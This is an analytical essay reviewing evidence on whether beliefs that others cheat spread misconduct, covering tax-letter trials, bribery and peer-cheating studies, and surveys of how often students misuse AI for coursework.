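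Whether "only three in ten don't pay" is good news depends on what the reader believed before. It should have reassured someone who thought that half the town never paid, but someone who had assumed that nearly everyone paid learned that many people get away with not paying. The figure also made compliance look better than it was, since it counted only people who had basically never paid, while the town collected about 40% of what it billed in a typical two-month cycle. Castro and Scartascini knew that some readers might conclude that evasion was more common than they had thought, and they found that different groups of taxpayers reacted differently, so the average effect of zero could combine increases in payment by some groups with decreases by others.

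The result was worse in Lambeth, an inner London borough that added a line to some of its council tax bills saying that 95% of residents pay. In a first trial with 7,346 households, 42.4% of those who got the line paid their first instalment in full, against 43.3% of those with the ordinary bill, a difference that chance could easily explain. Redesigning the bill to make it easier to read raised payment by about four points. The next year Lambeth tried the line again, now with 96%, on 52,742 households. Payment fell from 43.6% to 41.4%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance.

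Medway, a local authority in Kent, used the same figure of 96% and saw payment rise from 63.0% to 75.7%. The difference may lie in who read it. Medway wrote only to people who had already missed a payment, and told them that they were in a very small minority. Lambeth wrote to people who weren't late yet, many of whom would have paid anyway. To them, the news that 96% pay may have been mainly a reminder that 4% don't. Petrified Forest's old sign ran the same risk more openly. (Lambeth also has many residents who move on after a year or two and may not care what their neighbours do, and Medway's new letters differed from the old one in layout as well as wording.)

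Some messages of this kind do work outside Britain. In Peru, Lucia Del Carpio told property owners how many others in their district paid, and payments rose, though part of the rise came from the reminder itself. In Austria, a large trial with people suspected of evading the television licence fee found no overall effect from telling them how many others paid. Hallsworth and colleagues note some evidence that the message helped in areas where evasion was high, which fits the idea that these messages work when more people pay than the recipients expected.

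### How much is the norm worth?

Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, pooled around 70 randomised trials of tax letters and similar messages. In the typical trial, about a quarter of taxpayers paid without any prompting, and a simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Compared with a reminder alone, appeals to morale, including norm messages and appeals to duty and public services, added 1.4 points, and threats of audits and penalties added 3.2. Norm messages worked about as well as the other appeals to morale. The effects lasted a couple of months, and were larger for people who were already late and smaller in poor countries.

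An earlier version of the same analysis had less favorable results. Antinyan and Asatryan (2019) covered 41 studies and found that appeals to morale were ineffective on average. Messages about what other taxpayers do had no effect distinguishable from that of a neutral message. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report statistically significant results, which would make the published effects look bigger than the real ones. The later figure of 1.4 points is a small gain that took many more trials to find, and I wouldn't be surprised if some of it also came from selective reporting.

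Later British trials suggest that enforcement matters more than norms. In *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues tested 13 more messages on 105,379 late payers in 2012. "Paying your tax is the right thing to do" had no significant effect. "We will be checking how long it takes you to respond to this letter" raised payment by five percentage points. When they put the "nine out of ten" and "small minority" sentences before the warning, the gain was 4.4 points, so the norm added nothing. They didn't test a norm message alone in that trial.

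These results give only a limited idea of b (how strongly misuse responds to the believed share). If "nine out of ten" raised the average reader's estimate of how many people pay on time by 20 points, the gain of 1.3 to 2.1 points in the first British trial would put the tax equivalent of b at roughly 0.07 to 0.1. If the sentence raised the estimate by only five points, the same gain would mean 0.26 to 0.42. Hallsworth and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody asked recipients what they believed before and after getting the letters. A weak result could therefore mean either that beliefs hardly affect conduct or that a sentence from the tax office does little to change them.

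### Telling people that wrongdoing is common

The large field trials test whether good news about other people's behaviour makes people more honest. They don't test whether bad news makes people less honest, because tax offices are unlikely to write to people to say that most of their neighbours cheat. The evidence on bad news comes from surveys and games with smaller groups of people.

Ana Corbacho, Daniel Gingerich and colleagues used a household survey in Costa Rica to test whether believing corruption is common makes people more willing to bribe, and published the results in 2016 as *Corruption as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. They showed a randomly chosen group of respondents that a growing percentage of Costa Ricans had personally witnessed corruption. Taking in this information made people about 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would bribe a police officer. This fits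 the prediction about AI, and the effect is larger than most of those in the tax trials. But respondents were only telling an interviewer what they would do, with no money at stake.

Nic Cheeseman and Caryn Peiffer came closer to measuring actual behavior in *The Curse of Good Intentions*, a study in Lagos, Nigeria. They gave people from a representative sample of households one of five messages about corruption and the fight against it, then had them play a game in which they could choose to pay a bribe. The messages mostly failed to discourage bribery, and some made people more likely to bribe. The messages were most likely to backfire among people who already thought corruption was everywhere.

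That last result matters for campaigns against AI cheating. A poster that condemns cheating also reminds students of it, and those who already think that everyone cheats may take the poster as confirmation. On this evidence, a campaign can have that effect on them even if it never claims that cheating is common.

Unlike those two studies, a laboratory experiment by Mathieu Lefebvre, Pierre Pestieau and colleagues in Belgium, France and the Netherlands directly compared the effects of good and bad news. Participants chose an occupation and then decided how much tax to evade, with some risk of an audit. Beforehand, some learned the highest rates of evasion from earlier sessions and others learned the lowest. Learning the lowest rates did not reduce evasion. Learning the highest rates increased it, but only at certain audit probabilities. The pattern was much the same in all three countries.

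So does bad news about others move people more than good news does? In the one experiment here that sets them side by side, yes. That fits what Deutchman and colleagues found with their 80% and 20% figures. There is also an obvious reason to expect it wherever the bad behaviour pays: someone who is tempted to evade can use a bad example as an excuse, while a good example only asks him to give up money. But a laboratory game with limited effects is a thin basis for a general rule, and it would be a mistake to get the rule by comparing the 5 to 10 points from Costa Rica with the 1.4 points from the tax letters. One is a stated intention to bribe a policeman and the other is actual money from actual taxpayers, some of whom probably never read the letter. (Evidence on corruption news and exam cheating in Mexico comes closer to real misconduct.)

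### What doesn't carry over to AI misuse

The most effective British message depends on knowing who has misbehaved. HMRC could truthfully tell each recipient that he was among the few who hadn't paid, because its records showed who owed tax. A university mostly doesn't know which students have misused AI. It could tell all its students that most of them are honest, but that is the message Lambeth used rather than Medway's, and it would reach many students who had never thought of cheating.

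HMRC also had a true figure, since "nine out of ten" came from payment records. Any comparable figure for AI misuse has to come from what students say about themselves, and a student who has watched classmates copy essays from a chatbot may not believe it. Minnesota's letter had a milder version of this problem because it relied on audits, which miss some hidden income.

Late taxpayers can still pay, and most eventually do, so the message only had to get them to pay sooner. A student who has handed in a chatbot's essay can't easily take it back, and has another essay to write the next week. A message whose effect fades after a couple of months would need repeating every term, and repetition may not help, since a second letter had no added effect in Minnesota.

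The bribery studies may exaggerate the effect of believing that others misbehave, because a bribe needs someone to take it. If most police officers are corrupt, a driver who offers money is more likely to get off and less likely to be arrested for trying, so a driver who learns that corruption is common has more reason to expect a bribe to work. Corbacho and colleagues set out to test this mechanism. A student who uses a chatbot needs no accomplice, and learning that classmates use one too doesn't improve the essay it writes.

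The tax studies may understate how much believing that others cheat leads people to cheat. Someone who pays his income tax on time loses nothing when a stranger pays late, so the tax letters can't show how a student graded on a curve, whose grade can suffer when classmates cheat, would react to hearing that many of them do.

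## Does cheating spread among students?

In decades of surveys, students who think their classmates cheat have repeatedly been more likely to cheat themselves. The best-known surveys are by Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño, whose 1993 study of 5,904 American college students found that the main factor in a student's own cheating was believing that others cheated.

*Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao and colleagues, 2022) pooled 38 studies of this kind, covering 24,181 students. The average correlation between students' own cheating and the cheating they perceived around them was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 14% of the differences between students in how much they cheat. Among 50 published estimates for other factors, such as age, gender and conscientiousness, only those for a readiness to make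 excuses, psychopathy and impulsivity were higher, and chance could explain the differences.

The strength of the link also varies widely between studies. Zhao and colleagues started with 79 correlations and dropped as outliers 36 whose margins of error didn't overlap with that of the average. The full set averages 0.40 and includes one study at −0.10 and another at 0.79.

### What else could produce the correlation?

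A correlation of 0.37 doesn't show that believing others cheat makes students cheat. Nearly all the studies asked the same students about themselves and their peers, and several other things could make the two answers agree.

One possible explanation is projection, meaning that students who cheat assume others do too. Henslee, Settles and colleagues, in *Students' Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating*, cite a 2001 study in which students who cheated estimated that 31.2% of their peers did, while students who didn't cheat estimated 20.6%. In their own survey, they asked 703 first-year engineering students in Missouri whether they had ever cheated, and how common they thought cheating was at a university like theirs, from 0 to 100. In their model, an average student had about an 18% chance of having cheated, and an otherwise average student whose rating was 22 points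 higher had a 27% chance.

But these students had arrived only three weeks earlier, so much of the cheating they admitted to had probably happened in high school. Their beliefs about their new classmates can hardly have caused it. They may have assumed that their new classmates behaved as they did, or as the people at their old school did.

Shared circumstances can produce the same pattern even when students judge the amount of cheating accurately. Suppose that half the students at a college take courses with strict exams, where 10% cheat, and the other half take courses with lax exams, where 50% cheat. Every student knows the true figure for her own courses but ignores it when deciding whether to cheat. The correlation between perceived and own cheating is then 0.44, higher than the average that Zhao and colleagues found, although no student has influenced another.

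Students also choose their friends, so friends may cheat at similar rates without having influenced each other. Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, give the example of students who join a fraternity because it has a large collection of old exams. When a student does affect her friends, they also affect her, and survey data can't separate the two effects.

*Academic Misconduct Among Undergraduates Across Aotearoa* (Stephens, Absolum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,493 students in New Zealand. Students' own misconduct had a correlation of 0.49 with how often they had seen others cheat or directly known of it, but only 0.26 with general impressions, such as agreeing that most students ignore the rules. Perhaps seeing a peer cheat influences students more than believing that cheating is widespread, but students who cheat are also in a better position to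 see others do it. The most common form of misconduct in the survey was working with others on an assignment that the lecturer wanted done alone, and a student who does this has necessarily seen somebody else cheat.

### Cadets who had cheated in high school

To get past these problems, researchers need something that changes how much a student's classmates cheat but that she neither caused nor chose. Carrell and colleagues used her classmates' cheating in high school, before she met them. Their data came from anonymous surveys that Malmstrom had mailed, from 1986 on, to more than 4,900 graduates of the US military, naval and air force academies from the classes of 1959 to 2002. The 2,060 who replied reported whether they had cheated in high school and as cadets. Carrell and colleagues treated each four-year group at each academy as a set of peers.

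A cadet can't have caused his classmates' cheating in high school. He could have chosen an academy that attracted people like himself, but the admissions process limits this. Applicants need a nomination from a member of Congress, who has only a few places at each academy, so where they end up depends partly on which places are open that year.

Their model for the chance that a cadet cheats is, in simplified form,

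chance of cheating = baseline + 0.13 × (1 if he cheated in high school) + p × (share of his classmates who did)

where the baseline differs between academies and p measures the influence of peers. Carrell and colleagues put p at 0.34, or at 0.20 once they allowed for changes over time. The share of classmates who had cheated in high school ran from 26% in the most honest group to 73% in the least. Moving a cadet from the first to the second would raise his chance of cheating by 9 to 16 percentage points. That is a lot when only 16.7% of the graduates admitted cheating at an academy at all.

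The main estimate is that each additional high school cheater an academy admits leads to 0.33 to 0.47 additional college cheaters. This includes the 0.13 increase in the newcomer's own risk of cheating, so the effect on other students is 0.20 to 0.34.

Carrell and colleagues also estimated the effect of classmates' cheating at the academy itself, using their high school cheating to predict it. Each additional college cheater led to 0.61 to 0.75 more. If those new cheaters influence others in turn, and so on indefinitely, the total is between 1/(1 − 0.61) = 2.6 and 1/(1 − 0.75), or about 4. This total includes the original cheater, so the number of others is nearer two than the roughly three the researchers describe, and they regard even this as an upper bound.

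These figures are about as large as the multiplier of three in the Italian tax study. If students' beliefs track what their classmates do, the figures imply a b of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, well above the tax letters' 0.07 to 0.1 but short of the one-for-one response that a tipping point needs. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that people who cheated in high school affect their classmates only by cheating again, when they might also do so by tolerating other students' cheating.

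The study's results need some caution. In the earliest classes, cadets who had cheated in high school tended to end up together, though this pattern mostly disappears in later classes, where the estimates are similar. A harder problem is that graduates of some classes may have been franker than others. They would then admit to more cheating both in high school and at the academy, and it would look as if their peers had corrupted them. Carrell and colleagues checked the survey against disciplinary records at one academy and found that the number of honour cases rose and fell with the number of admitted cheaters, at roughly one case for every three. This makes the answers about cheating at the academy more credible, but there was no such check on high school cheating.

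Carrell and colleagues found that classmates who had cheated often in high school had more influence on cadets with lower class rank. The estimated influence was 0.08 for the top quarter of the class, which could be due to chance, then 0.20 and 0.39 for the next two quarters, and 0.58 for the bottom quarter.

Carrell and colleagues conclude that cheating spreads through tolerance rather than overstretched enforcement. At the two academies with less cheating, cadets who knew of a violation were more likely to report it and less likely to let it pass. This evidence is thin because there are only three academies to compare. Fear of punishment would also produce the same difference, since a cheater is more likely to get caught where classmates report more. Ortiz, Oraker and colleagues, including Malmstrom, surveyed 2,465 graduates of classes up to 2010 for *Dishonesty and hypocrisy in service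 academy honor systems* and also named toleration by fellow cadets as the greatest contributor to violations.

None of this evidence measures what students believe about their classmates. Carrell and colleagues knew how many of a cadet's classmates had cheated, but not how many he thought had, though cadets live and train together and so had plenty of chances to see who cheated.

### An actor in a T-shirt

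In a laboratory experiment, researchers can know exactly what each participant sees. In *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2009), 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University worked on a set of 20 number grids, looking in each for a pair that added up to 10. They had five minutes, too little time for anyone to finish, and earned 50 cents for each grid solved. In one condition the experimenter checked the answers. In the others, students shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope, so they could claim whatever they liked.

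In two of the shredding conditions, an actor posing as a student stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt or one from the University of Pittsburgh, the other big university in town.

Students who could shred their answers claimed to have solved over 50% more grids than students whose answers the experimenter checked. Some students also saw an actor cheat by claiming to have solved all 20. When he appeared to be from their own university, they claimed more than students who saw no actor, and 9 of 37 claimed all 20 themselves. When he wore a rival university's shirt, they claimed less than students who saw no actor, and only 1 of 28 claimed all 20. Both groups saw someone get away with cheating, so a lower perceived risk of getting caught can't explain the difference between them.

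In a second experiment, with 92 students, the actor only asked aloud whether cheating was allowed, and the experimenter told him he could do as he pleased. Students who heard this exchange cheated less than those who didn't. Gino and colleagues think the question made students pay attention to their own standards.

The results would matter a good deal for AI if they were reliable, but the experiments were small and poorly documented. Gino and colleagues assigned whole sessions to conditions, leaving about three sessions per condition in the first experiment and two in the second. Since 2023, Gino has also faced accusations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), part of a project in which her co-authors documented the sources of data for their joint papers, reports that neither Ayal nor Ariely ever had the raw data for this one. No data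 are available to reproduce the results. That doesn't show they are wrong, but it would be unwise to build much on them.

Ayal defends the finding by pointing to studies with similar results. In one, from 2022, people behaved worse after seeing a member of their own group behave immorally, provided the act wasn't too extreme, and better after seeing an outsider do it. In another, from 2019, people cheated more when members of their own group were watching than when outsiders were. But that study shows how being watched affects cheating, not whether seeing someone else cheat makes people cheat.

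In Cialdini's 1990 littering experiment, people who saw someone drop litter in a clean place littered less than those who hadn't, while in a dirty place they littered more. Gino and colleagues report this result backwards. Seeing one person litter in a clean place may remind onlookers that nobody else does. By the same reasoning, one student caught using a chatbot in a mostly honest class could make the others less likely to cheat, if they know that the class is mostly honest.

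### Hearing that others cheat

Reading a headline that says "everyone cheats" is different from seeing someone cheat. A student who sees a friend paste a chatbot's essay into a document learns how to do it, that it works and that nothing happens afterwards. The headline presents a statistic that conveys little of this, and she can doubt it more easily than what she saw, but it seems to describe thousands of people rather than one.

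Die-roll experiments address this question more directly. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and gets paid accordingly. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but a fair die shows each number about a sixth of the time, so researchers can estimate how much a group lied from how often it reports the well-paid numbers. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, ran such an experiment with 466 people to find out why knowing of others' violations makes people commit their own. Nobody could be punished for lying, so learning about others' violations couldn't encourage lying by making it feel safer, as it might outside the laboratory. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, a later paper on workplaces, cites the experiment as laboratory evidence that norm-breaking is contagious.

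In another die-roll experiment, published in 2013, Heiko Rauhut had people guess how many others in their group had lied and then told some of them the true number. Those who had guessed too low went on to lie more than people who got no information, and those who had guessed too high lied less. So information about liars can increase or reduce lying, depending on what people believed before. The claim that everybody cheats can only increase it, because nobody's earlier guess could have been higher.

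*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 experiments on lying and found that people lie surprisingly little, even when lying pays and nobody can catch them. In one of the paper's new experiments, shifting people's beliefs about what others would report didn't detectably change their own reports. This experiment directly tested whether belief changes conduct, but it involved no competition, no risk and no classmate to impress. A student's situation usually includes at least one of those.

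### Corruption in the news and copying in exams

The best evidence that news alone can increase cheating comes from Mexico, where the news was about corrupt local officials, not students. Ajzenman (2021), in *The Power of Example*, combined records of local government corruption with data on cheating in school tests. After the public learned of the corruption, cheating by secondary school students rose and stayed higher for over a year. According to the American Economic Association, which published the paper, students became 10 percent more likely to cheat. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, 20 cheaters in every 100 students would become 22. The effect was clear only for the worst quarter of corruption cases, and any effect of milder cases could have been chance.

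In an earlier version of the paper, Ajzenman found a larger effect among older students, who presumably follow the news more, and in places where people had thought the ruling party was honest, so the revelations came as a surprise. In a 2018 draft, Ajzenman also reported a larger effect where people had more exposure to local media. These results fit the idea that students changed their behavior because they had learned something new about how others act.

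The Mexican result differs from the one in Lagos, where messages about corruption were most likely to backfire among people who already thought it was everywhere. The two results needn't conflict, since the Lagos messages may only have reminded people of what they already believed, while people in Mexico learned something new from the news. If students react to AI headlines as Mexican students did to the corruption news, the headlines should do the most harm where students still assume their classmates are honest.

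Survey interviews suggest why students might have reacted. Compared with similar people interviewed just before a revelation, those interviewed just after described themselves as less honest and were more likely to think that people have to cheat to succeed. Thinking that cheating is necessary resembles the fear of losing out, while describing oneself as less honest sounds more like a change in standards.

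Two things limit what the study implies for AI. The news was about officials stealing public money, so it did not show students how many of their classmates copy in exams. News about students would be more relevant to a student's decision, and its effect could well be larger. Teachers also hear the news, and if some of them supervised exams less strictly afterwards, cheating would rise even if students' attitudes stayed the same.

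### How common was cheating before chatbots?

Anyone who said in 2005 that most students cheat had figures to support it. The answers depend heavily on the question, though.

| Who answered | When | Share admitting it | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates of the three US military academies | Classes of 1959–2002 | 16.7% | Breaking the academic side of the honour code as a cadet |
| Recent graduates of colleges in a US web survey | Published in 2005 | About 70% | Some form of academic cheating |
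| Undergraduates at one New Zealand institution | 2012 and 2017 | 77.4% and 75.9% | Any of eight kinds of misconduct |
| Undergraduates at seven New Zealand institutions | 2022 | 64.8% | Any of 27 kinds of misconduct in the past year |

Stephens and colleagues collected the last of these figures in the two months before ChatGPT came out. About two-thirds of students reported breaking the rules in the past year, but fewer than 1% had got or paid someone else to do their work. It was more common to have worked together on an individual assignment (30.3%) or listed sources they hadn't used or read (21.2%). Already, 14.8% said they had handed in work done by AI, such as an online text generator.

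The sample also isn't representative. On average, only 15.6% of the students invited at each institution replied, and the share admitting misconduct ranged from 39.3% to 73.1% across institutions.

The same people can also behave very differently in different places. Of the academy graduates in the survey by Carrell and colleagues, 52.6% admitted cheating in high school, about three times the share who admitted cheating as cadets. The academies had honour codes, regular lessons on honour and the threat of expulsion. Their careful selection of students can't explain the fall, because the survey compares the same people at both stages. Shame might explain some of it, since graduates may find it easier to admit copying at 16 than breaking an oath.

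Overestimates of other people's cheating are also not new, though some of the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Henslee and colleagues cite a Taiwanese survey in which 48.8% of students believed that their peers falsified or concealed research data, while 28.3% admitted doing so, and treat the difference as a misperception. But a student who thinks that some of her peers falsify data is right even if only a few do. To show an overestimate, researchers have to compare students' estimates of how many peers cheat with how many actually do.

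## How much do students misuse AI, and how much do they think others do?

Few American students say they cut corners with AI, but about half think their peers do. Bruce Sacerdote, an economist at Dartmouth College, and his colleague Mason Parris-Bacon surveyed 1,003 students at four-year colleges in September 2026. According to Dartmouth (2026), 11% said they used AI to find answers to problem sets, and 49% thought their peers did. 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing, and 50% thought their peers did. In the same survey, 70% said AI had made take-home work unfair, and 39% felt they had to use AI because their peers did.

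The students came from the polling company College Pulse's panel, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent American students as a whole. They asked students about their peers first, then about their own habits. The order may matter, since someone who has just said that everybody pastes AI text may find it easier to admit doing the same, or may be more eager to seem different.

Neither behaviour is always misuse, but both are much closer to it than simply using AI, which is far more common. The share of British undergraduates using AI for assessed work was 88% in December 2024 and 94% in Stephenson and Armstrong's 2026 survey. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) cites surveys by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of American undergraduates used AI every week. At one American university, the weekly figure was 84% in spring 2026, according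 to a summary by the blogger levon003 (2026) in *Research paper*.

### What does "49% think their peers do" mean?

The 49% is the share of students who say their peers look up answers, not students' estimate of how many peers do. As with the Taiwanese survey of falsified data, a student who says this can be right even if only a few of her peers do it. So the gap between 11% and 49% is not a gap between the true rate and the rate students imagine.

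Suppose that 11% of students look up problem-set answers. Each student knows exactly what six classmates do, and says "my peers do this" if at least one of them does. The chance that none of the six does is 0.89⁶, or about 50%, so about half of all students would say that their peers look up answers. The survey would show 11% against 50% even though every student answered honestly and judged their classmates correctly.

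In a survey of 1,201 Dartmouth undergraduates that began in June 2026, 66.4% said they frequently used AI to explain difficult concepts, and 72.3% said their peers did (Contractor and Reyes, 2026, *Generative AI in Higher Education*). Students seem to have taken "my peers do this" to mean something like "most people do this." If knowing one such person had been enough for a yes, nearly all of them would have said yes about a habit that two-thirds of them share. For drafting essays, the figures were 17.0% and 63.4%. If students meant that most of their peers draft essays with AI, then either 63.4% of students are wrong or far more than 17% do it.

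(Contractor and Reyes describe 72.3% and 63.4% as the share of peers that students think do these things, while Dartmouth describes its national figures as the share of students who think their peers do. The essay gap is large on either reading.)

### Does the average Chicago student use AI?

The University of Chicago study has a similar problem. Of 338 undergraduates, 60% said they used AI, and 90% said the average student did. Alex Imas, an economist on the team, said in August 2025 that they had run the survey that winter.

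The team used indirect questioning, which asks people about both their own behavior and their peers' and compares the answers. People may be ashamed to admit something about themselves but feel no shame in saying it about others. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that both answers should on average estimate the same number, because each respondent belongs to the same population as the peers. If the figure for peers is much higher, people are probably hiding what they do.

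The reasoning fails for a yes-or-no question about the average student. If 60% of students use AI, all 338 respondents could say that the average student uses it without anyone lying or misjudging. Their answers to that question would show how many respondents think most students use AI, while their answers about themselves would show how many students use it.

In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that the median respondent thought others used AI four to five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day. Since 40% said they didn't use AI at all, the median student must have reported using it less often than most users do. That is hard to reconcile with a typical student using AI four or five days a week, so respondents were probably wrong about their peers, untruthful about themselves, or both.

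To find out which, the team showed the 60% and 90% figures to 98 other undergraduates and asked them to explain the difference. Most pointed to shame, and the researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a main cause. Imas thought the true figure was close to 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on laptops when he teaches, but he said the team had no ground truth and he had no idea what the students were using ChatGPT for.

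The follow-up survey is weaker evidence than it looks because students had to guess why other students had answered as they did, and the accuracy of such guesses is what is in doubt. Someone who overestimates how much her classmates use AI will naturally conclude that those who deny it are lying. One respondent quoted in The Hechinger Report gave the opposite explanation, that a small group relies on AI for coursework and its habits make some students assume that most do.

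### Do students think their peers follow the rules?

The University of Michigan survey comes closer to measuring misuse because it asked about following AI rules. Communication professor Josh Pasek and undergraduate Hailey Gabron ran it in fall 2025. In *Results of the Fall 2025 U-M Undergraduate Student GenAI Sentiment Survey*, 78% of respondents said they always or usually followed AI policies, but 80% thought their peers did so only sometimes, rarely or never. While 20% said they always or usually used AI, 74% thought their peers used it that often.

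The point about the average student can't explain these gaps. If 78% of students mostly follow the rules, the typical student does too, and four out of five respondents are wrong about the typical student. The gaps must come from students misjudging their peers, students misreporting their own behavior, or the makeup of the sample. The 1,611 responses came from courses whose instructors had volunteered to pass on the survey, and 40% of respondents were from the business school.

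Students at Michigan can misjudge one another in good faith because AI rules vary. When asked what policies they had encountered, 61% of respondents said that AI was not allowed for any purpose, 18% said that it was allowed for all purposes, and 20% said that there was a policy but they couldn't tell what it was. A student whose course bans AI may see a friend using a chatbot for a course that permits it and think the friend is cheating.

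### When students had to name a percentage

Asking students to estimate a percentage avoids the ambiguity of "my peers do this". Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes did so in a survey at Middlebury College in Vermont from December 2024 to February 2025. On average, students thought that 64.5% of their fellow students regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, and 62.0% of the same 474 respondents said they used it at least occasionally. The gap was 2.5 points, compared with 30 or 40 points elsewhere.

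Whether students overestimated or underestimated their peers' AI use depends on what "regularly" means. Contractor and Reyes matched it with "at least a few times a month". In their full sample, 82.7% of students used AI during the semester, and 36.9% used it at least a few times a week. If "regularly" meant "ever", students underestimated their peers by 18 points, and if it meant "at least a few times a week", they overestimated them by 28. Contractor and Reyes also point out that the question about peers covered only schoolwork, while the question about one's own use could include other purposes.

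Individual estimates varied widely, so even an accurate average can hide large errors. Groups that used AI more also thought that more of their peers did, which suggests some projection, but the effect was small. Across groups defined by gender, race and type of high school, reported use ranged from 53% to 81%, while average estimates ranged only from 63% to 69%.

The most important difference from the other surveys is that Middlebury students estimated use, not misuse. The college has no general ban on AI, so students have less reason to hide using it. The near-match at Middlebury resembles the small gap at Dartmouth for explaining concepts, which few people would be ashamed of. It doesn't show that students would be as accurate about cheating. (Contractor and Reyes did ask how likely students were to use AI in a class that banned it, and 13.3% said they were likely or extremely likely to.)

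### Letting students confess in secret

When researchers ask students directly whether they have cheated with AI, about one in ten says yes. Philip Newton of Swansea University surveyed 733 British undergraduates in August 2024 for *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025). Of these students, 8.9% said they had used AI to cheat in the past year, and another 9.4% said they had used it but didn't know whether that was cheating.

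A list experiment lets students admit to cheating without anyone, even the researcher, knowing who did. Newton divided students into two groups. One group read six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and reported only how many were true. The other group read the same six plus a seventh, that they had used AI to cheat on a university assessment in the past 12 months. If the second group's average count is 0.2 higher, about 20% of students must have counted the seventh statement as true.

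By this method, Newton estimated that 21.9% had cheated with AI. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a similar result from four schools of Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam in May 2023. Students who read four harmless statements counted 1.821 of them as true on average, while those whose list also said that they had cheated with ChatGPT counted 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated, though only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. In both countries, the list experiment produced a figure about two and a half times as high as the direct question.

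The estimates are imprecise because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. Newton's 21.9% has a standard error of 6.5 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 35%. The Vietnamese figure is no more precise, and the results for smaller groups can be impossible. Nguyen and Goto estimate that about 33% of the older female students had cheated, 43 points more than among the newer ones, which would put the newer ones at minus 10%.

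Some of the difference between the methods may come from uncertainty rather than lying. A list experiment doesn't let students answer "I don't know if it was cheating", so unsure students who counted the statement as true would raise the estimate without hiding anything. In Newton's data, 8.9% said yes and 9.4% were unsure, a total of 18.3%, which is close to the list estimate of 21.9%.

Newton also asked students what they had done, and 178 wrote a comment. Only 29, or 4% of the 733, described having AI write most of what they handed in, and 44 had used it to plan their work or get started. One student had asked a chatbot for help when stuck on a question and called this cheating, while another had one write an essay plan and said it was not. What students count as cheating therefore does not always match misuse, since a student may feel guilty about something her university allows or see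 nothing wrong with something it forbids.

In Vietnam, the gap between direct answers and the list experiment disappeared when students were asked about the future. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, against an estimated 21.6% in the list experiment. Perhaps they feared punishment more than shame. The university fails first-time offenders in the subject concerned and can expel repeat offenders, but it can hardly punish an intention. If students had hidden past cheating mainly out of shame, they should have hidden their plans too. This is weak evidence against the Chicago team's explanation, though the two groups of students differ in many ways and the estimates are rough.

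Another method, randomised response, uses chance to keep each student's true answer private. In a common version, each student secretly flips a coin, says yes on heads, and answers truthfully on tails. If 58% say yes, 50 points of that come from heads. The other 8 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 16% of students have done what the question asks about. *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks* (Reiter, Jörling and colleagues, published online in February 2025) used a randomised response method with 498 students at a large European university. According to Contractor and Reyes, 16% had used AI in an exam or assignment without saying so, while 69% had used it for university work at all. Asking about undeclared use measures misuse more closely than asking about "cheating", since students don't have to judge themselves.

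Neither method helps with students who deceive themselves. Imas points out that using chance to hide people's answers works better when they fear others' judgment than when they don't want to admit something to themselves.

### So how common is misuse?

The largest study of American students, Igor Chirikov's survey from spring 2024, also used an indirect method but gives a lower figure. According to Chirikov's interview with Kapoor, at least 9% of the students who used AI had used it to cheat. About two-thirds of students used AI, so this is roughly 6% of all students. Chirikov calls the numbers conservative because they include only students who recognised that their use wasn't allowed.

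| Students and date | What counted | Asked directly | Asked indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One university in Vietnam, May 2023 (Nguyen and Goto) | Had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| 20 American public universities, spring 2024 (Kapoor) | Had used AI to cheat, among AI users | | At least 9% |
| British undergraduates, August 2024 (Newton) | Had cheated with AI in the past year | 8.9% | 21.9% |
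| One European university, published February 2025 (Reiter and colleagues) | Had used AI without saying so | | 16% |
| University of Michigan, fall 2025 (University of Michigan) | Followed AI rules only sometimes or less | About 22% | |
| American four-year colleges, September 2026 (Dartmouth) | Pasted AI text with little editing | 8% | |

The highest of these estimates leaves about three-quarters of students who hadn't cheated with AI, so "everyone" was a large exaggeration when researchers collected them. The indirect estimates date from 2023 to about 2024, though, and Chirikov says that the 2024 data feel like something "from a past life already." Misuse may well have grown since. In that survey, 26% of students who used AI daily had cheated with it, compared with 7% of those who used it monthly, and students now use AI much more often. (Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads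 to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.)

As a rough guess for 2026, about 20% of American students paste AI text with little editing and about 27% look up problem-set answers. This assumes that indirect questions would give rates two and a half times as high as the direct answers in the Dartmouth survey. That ratio comes from questions about cheating, and it would be lower for behaviour that students find less embarrassing.

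Programming students may misuse AI more, or perhaps admit it more readily. In the pilot study *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), about a third of the students who had used AI to generate code admitted to plagiarizing with it. The researchers concluded that students are willing to admit this in an anonymous survey. But only one of the 15 students they invited to an interview agreed, and without an indirect measure they couldn't tell how many had plagiarized but not admitted it in the survey. Most respondents used AI to fix bugs, which a course may or may not allow.

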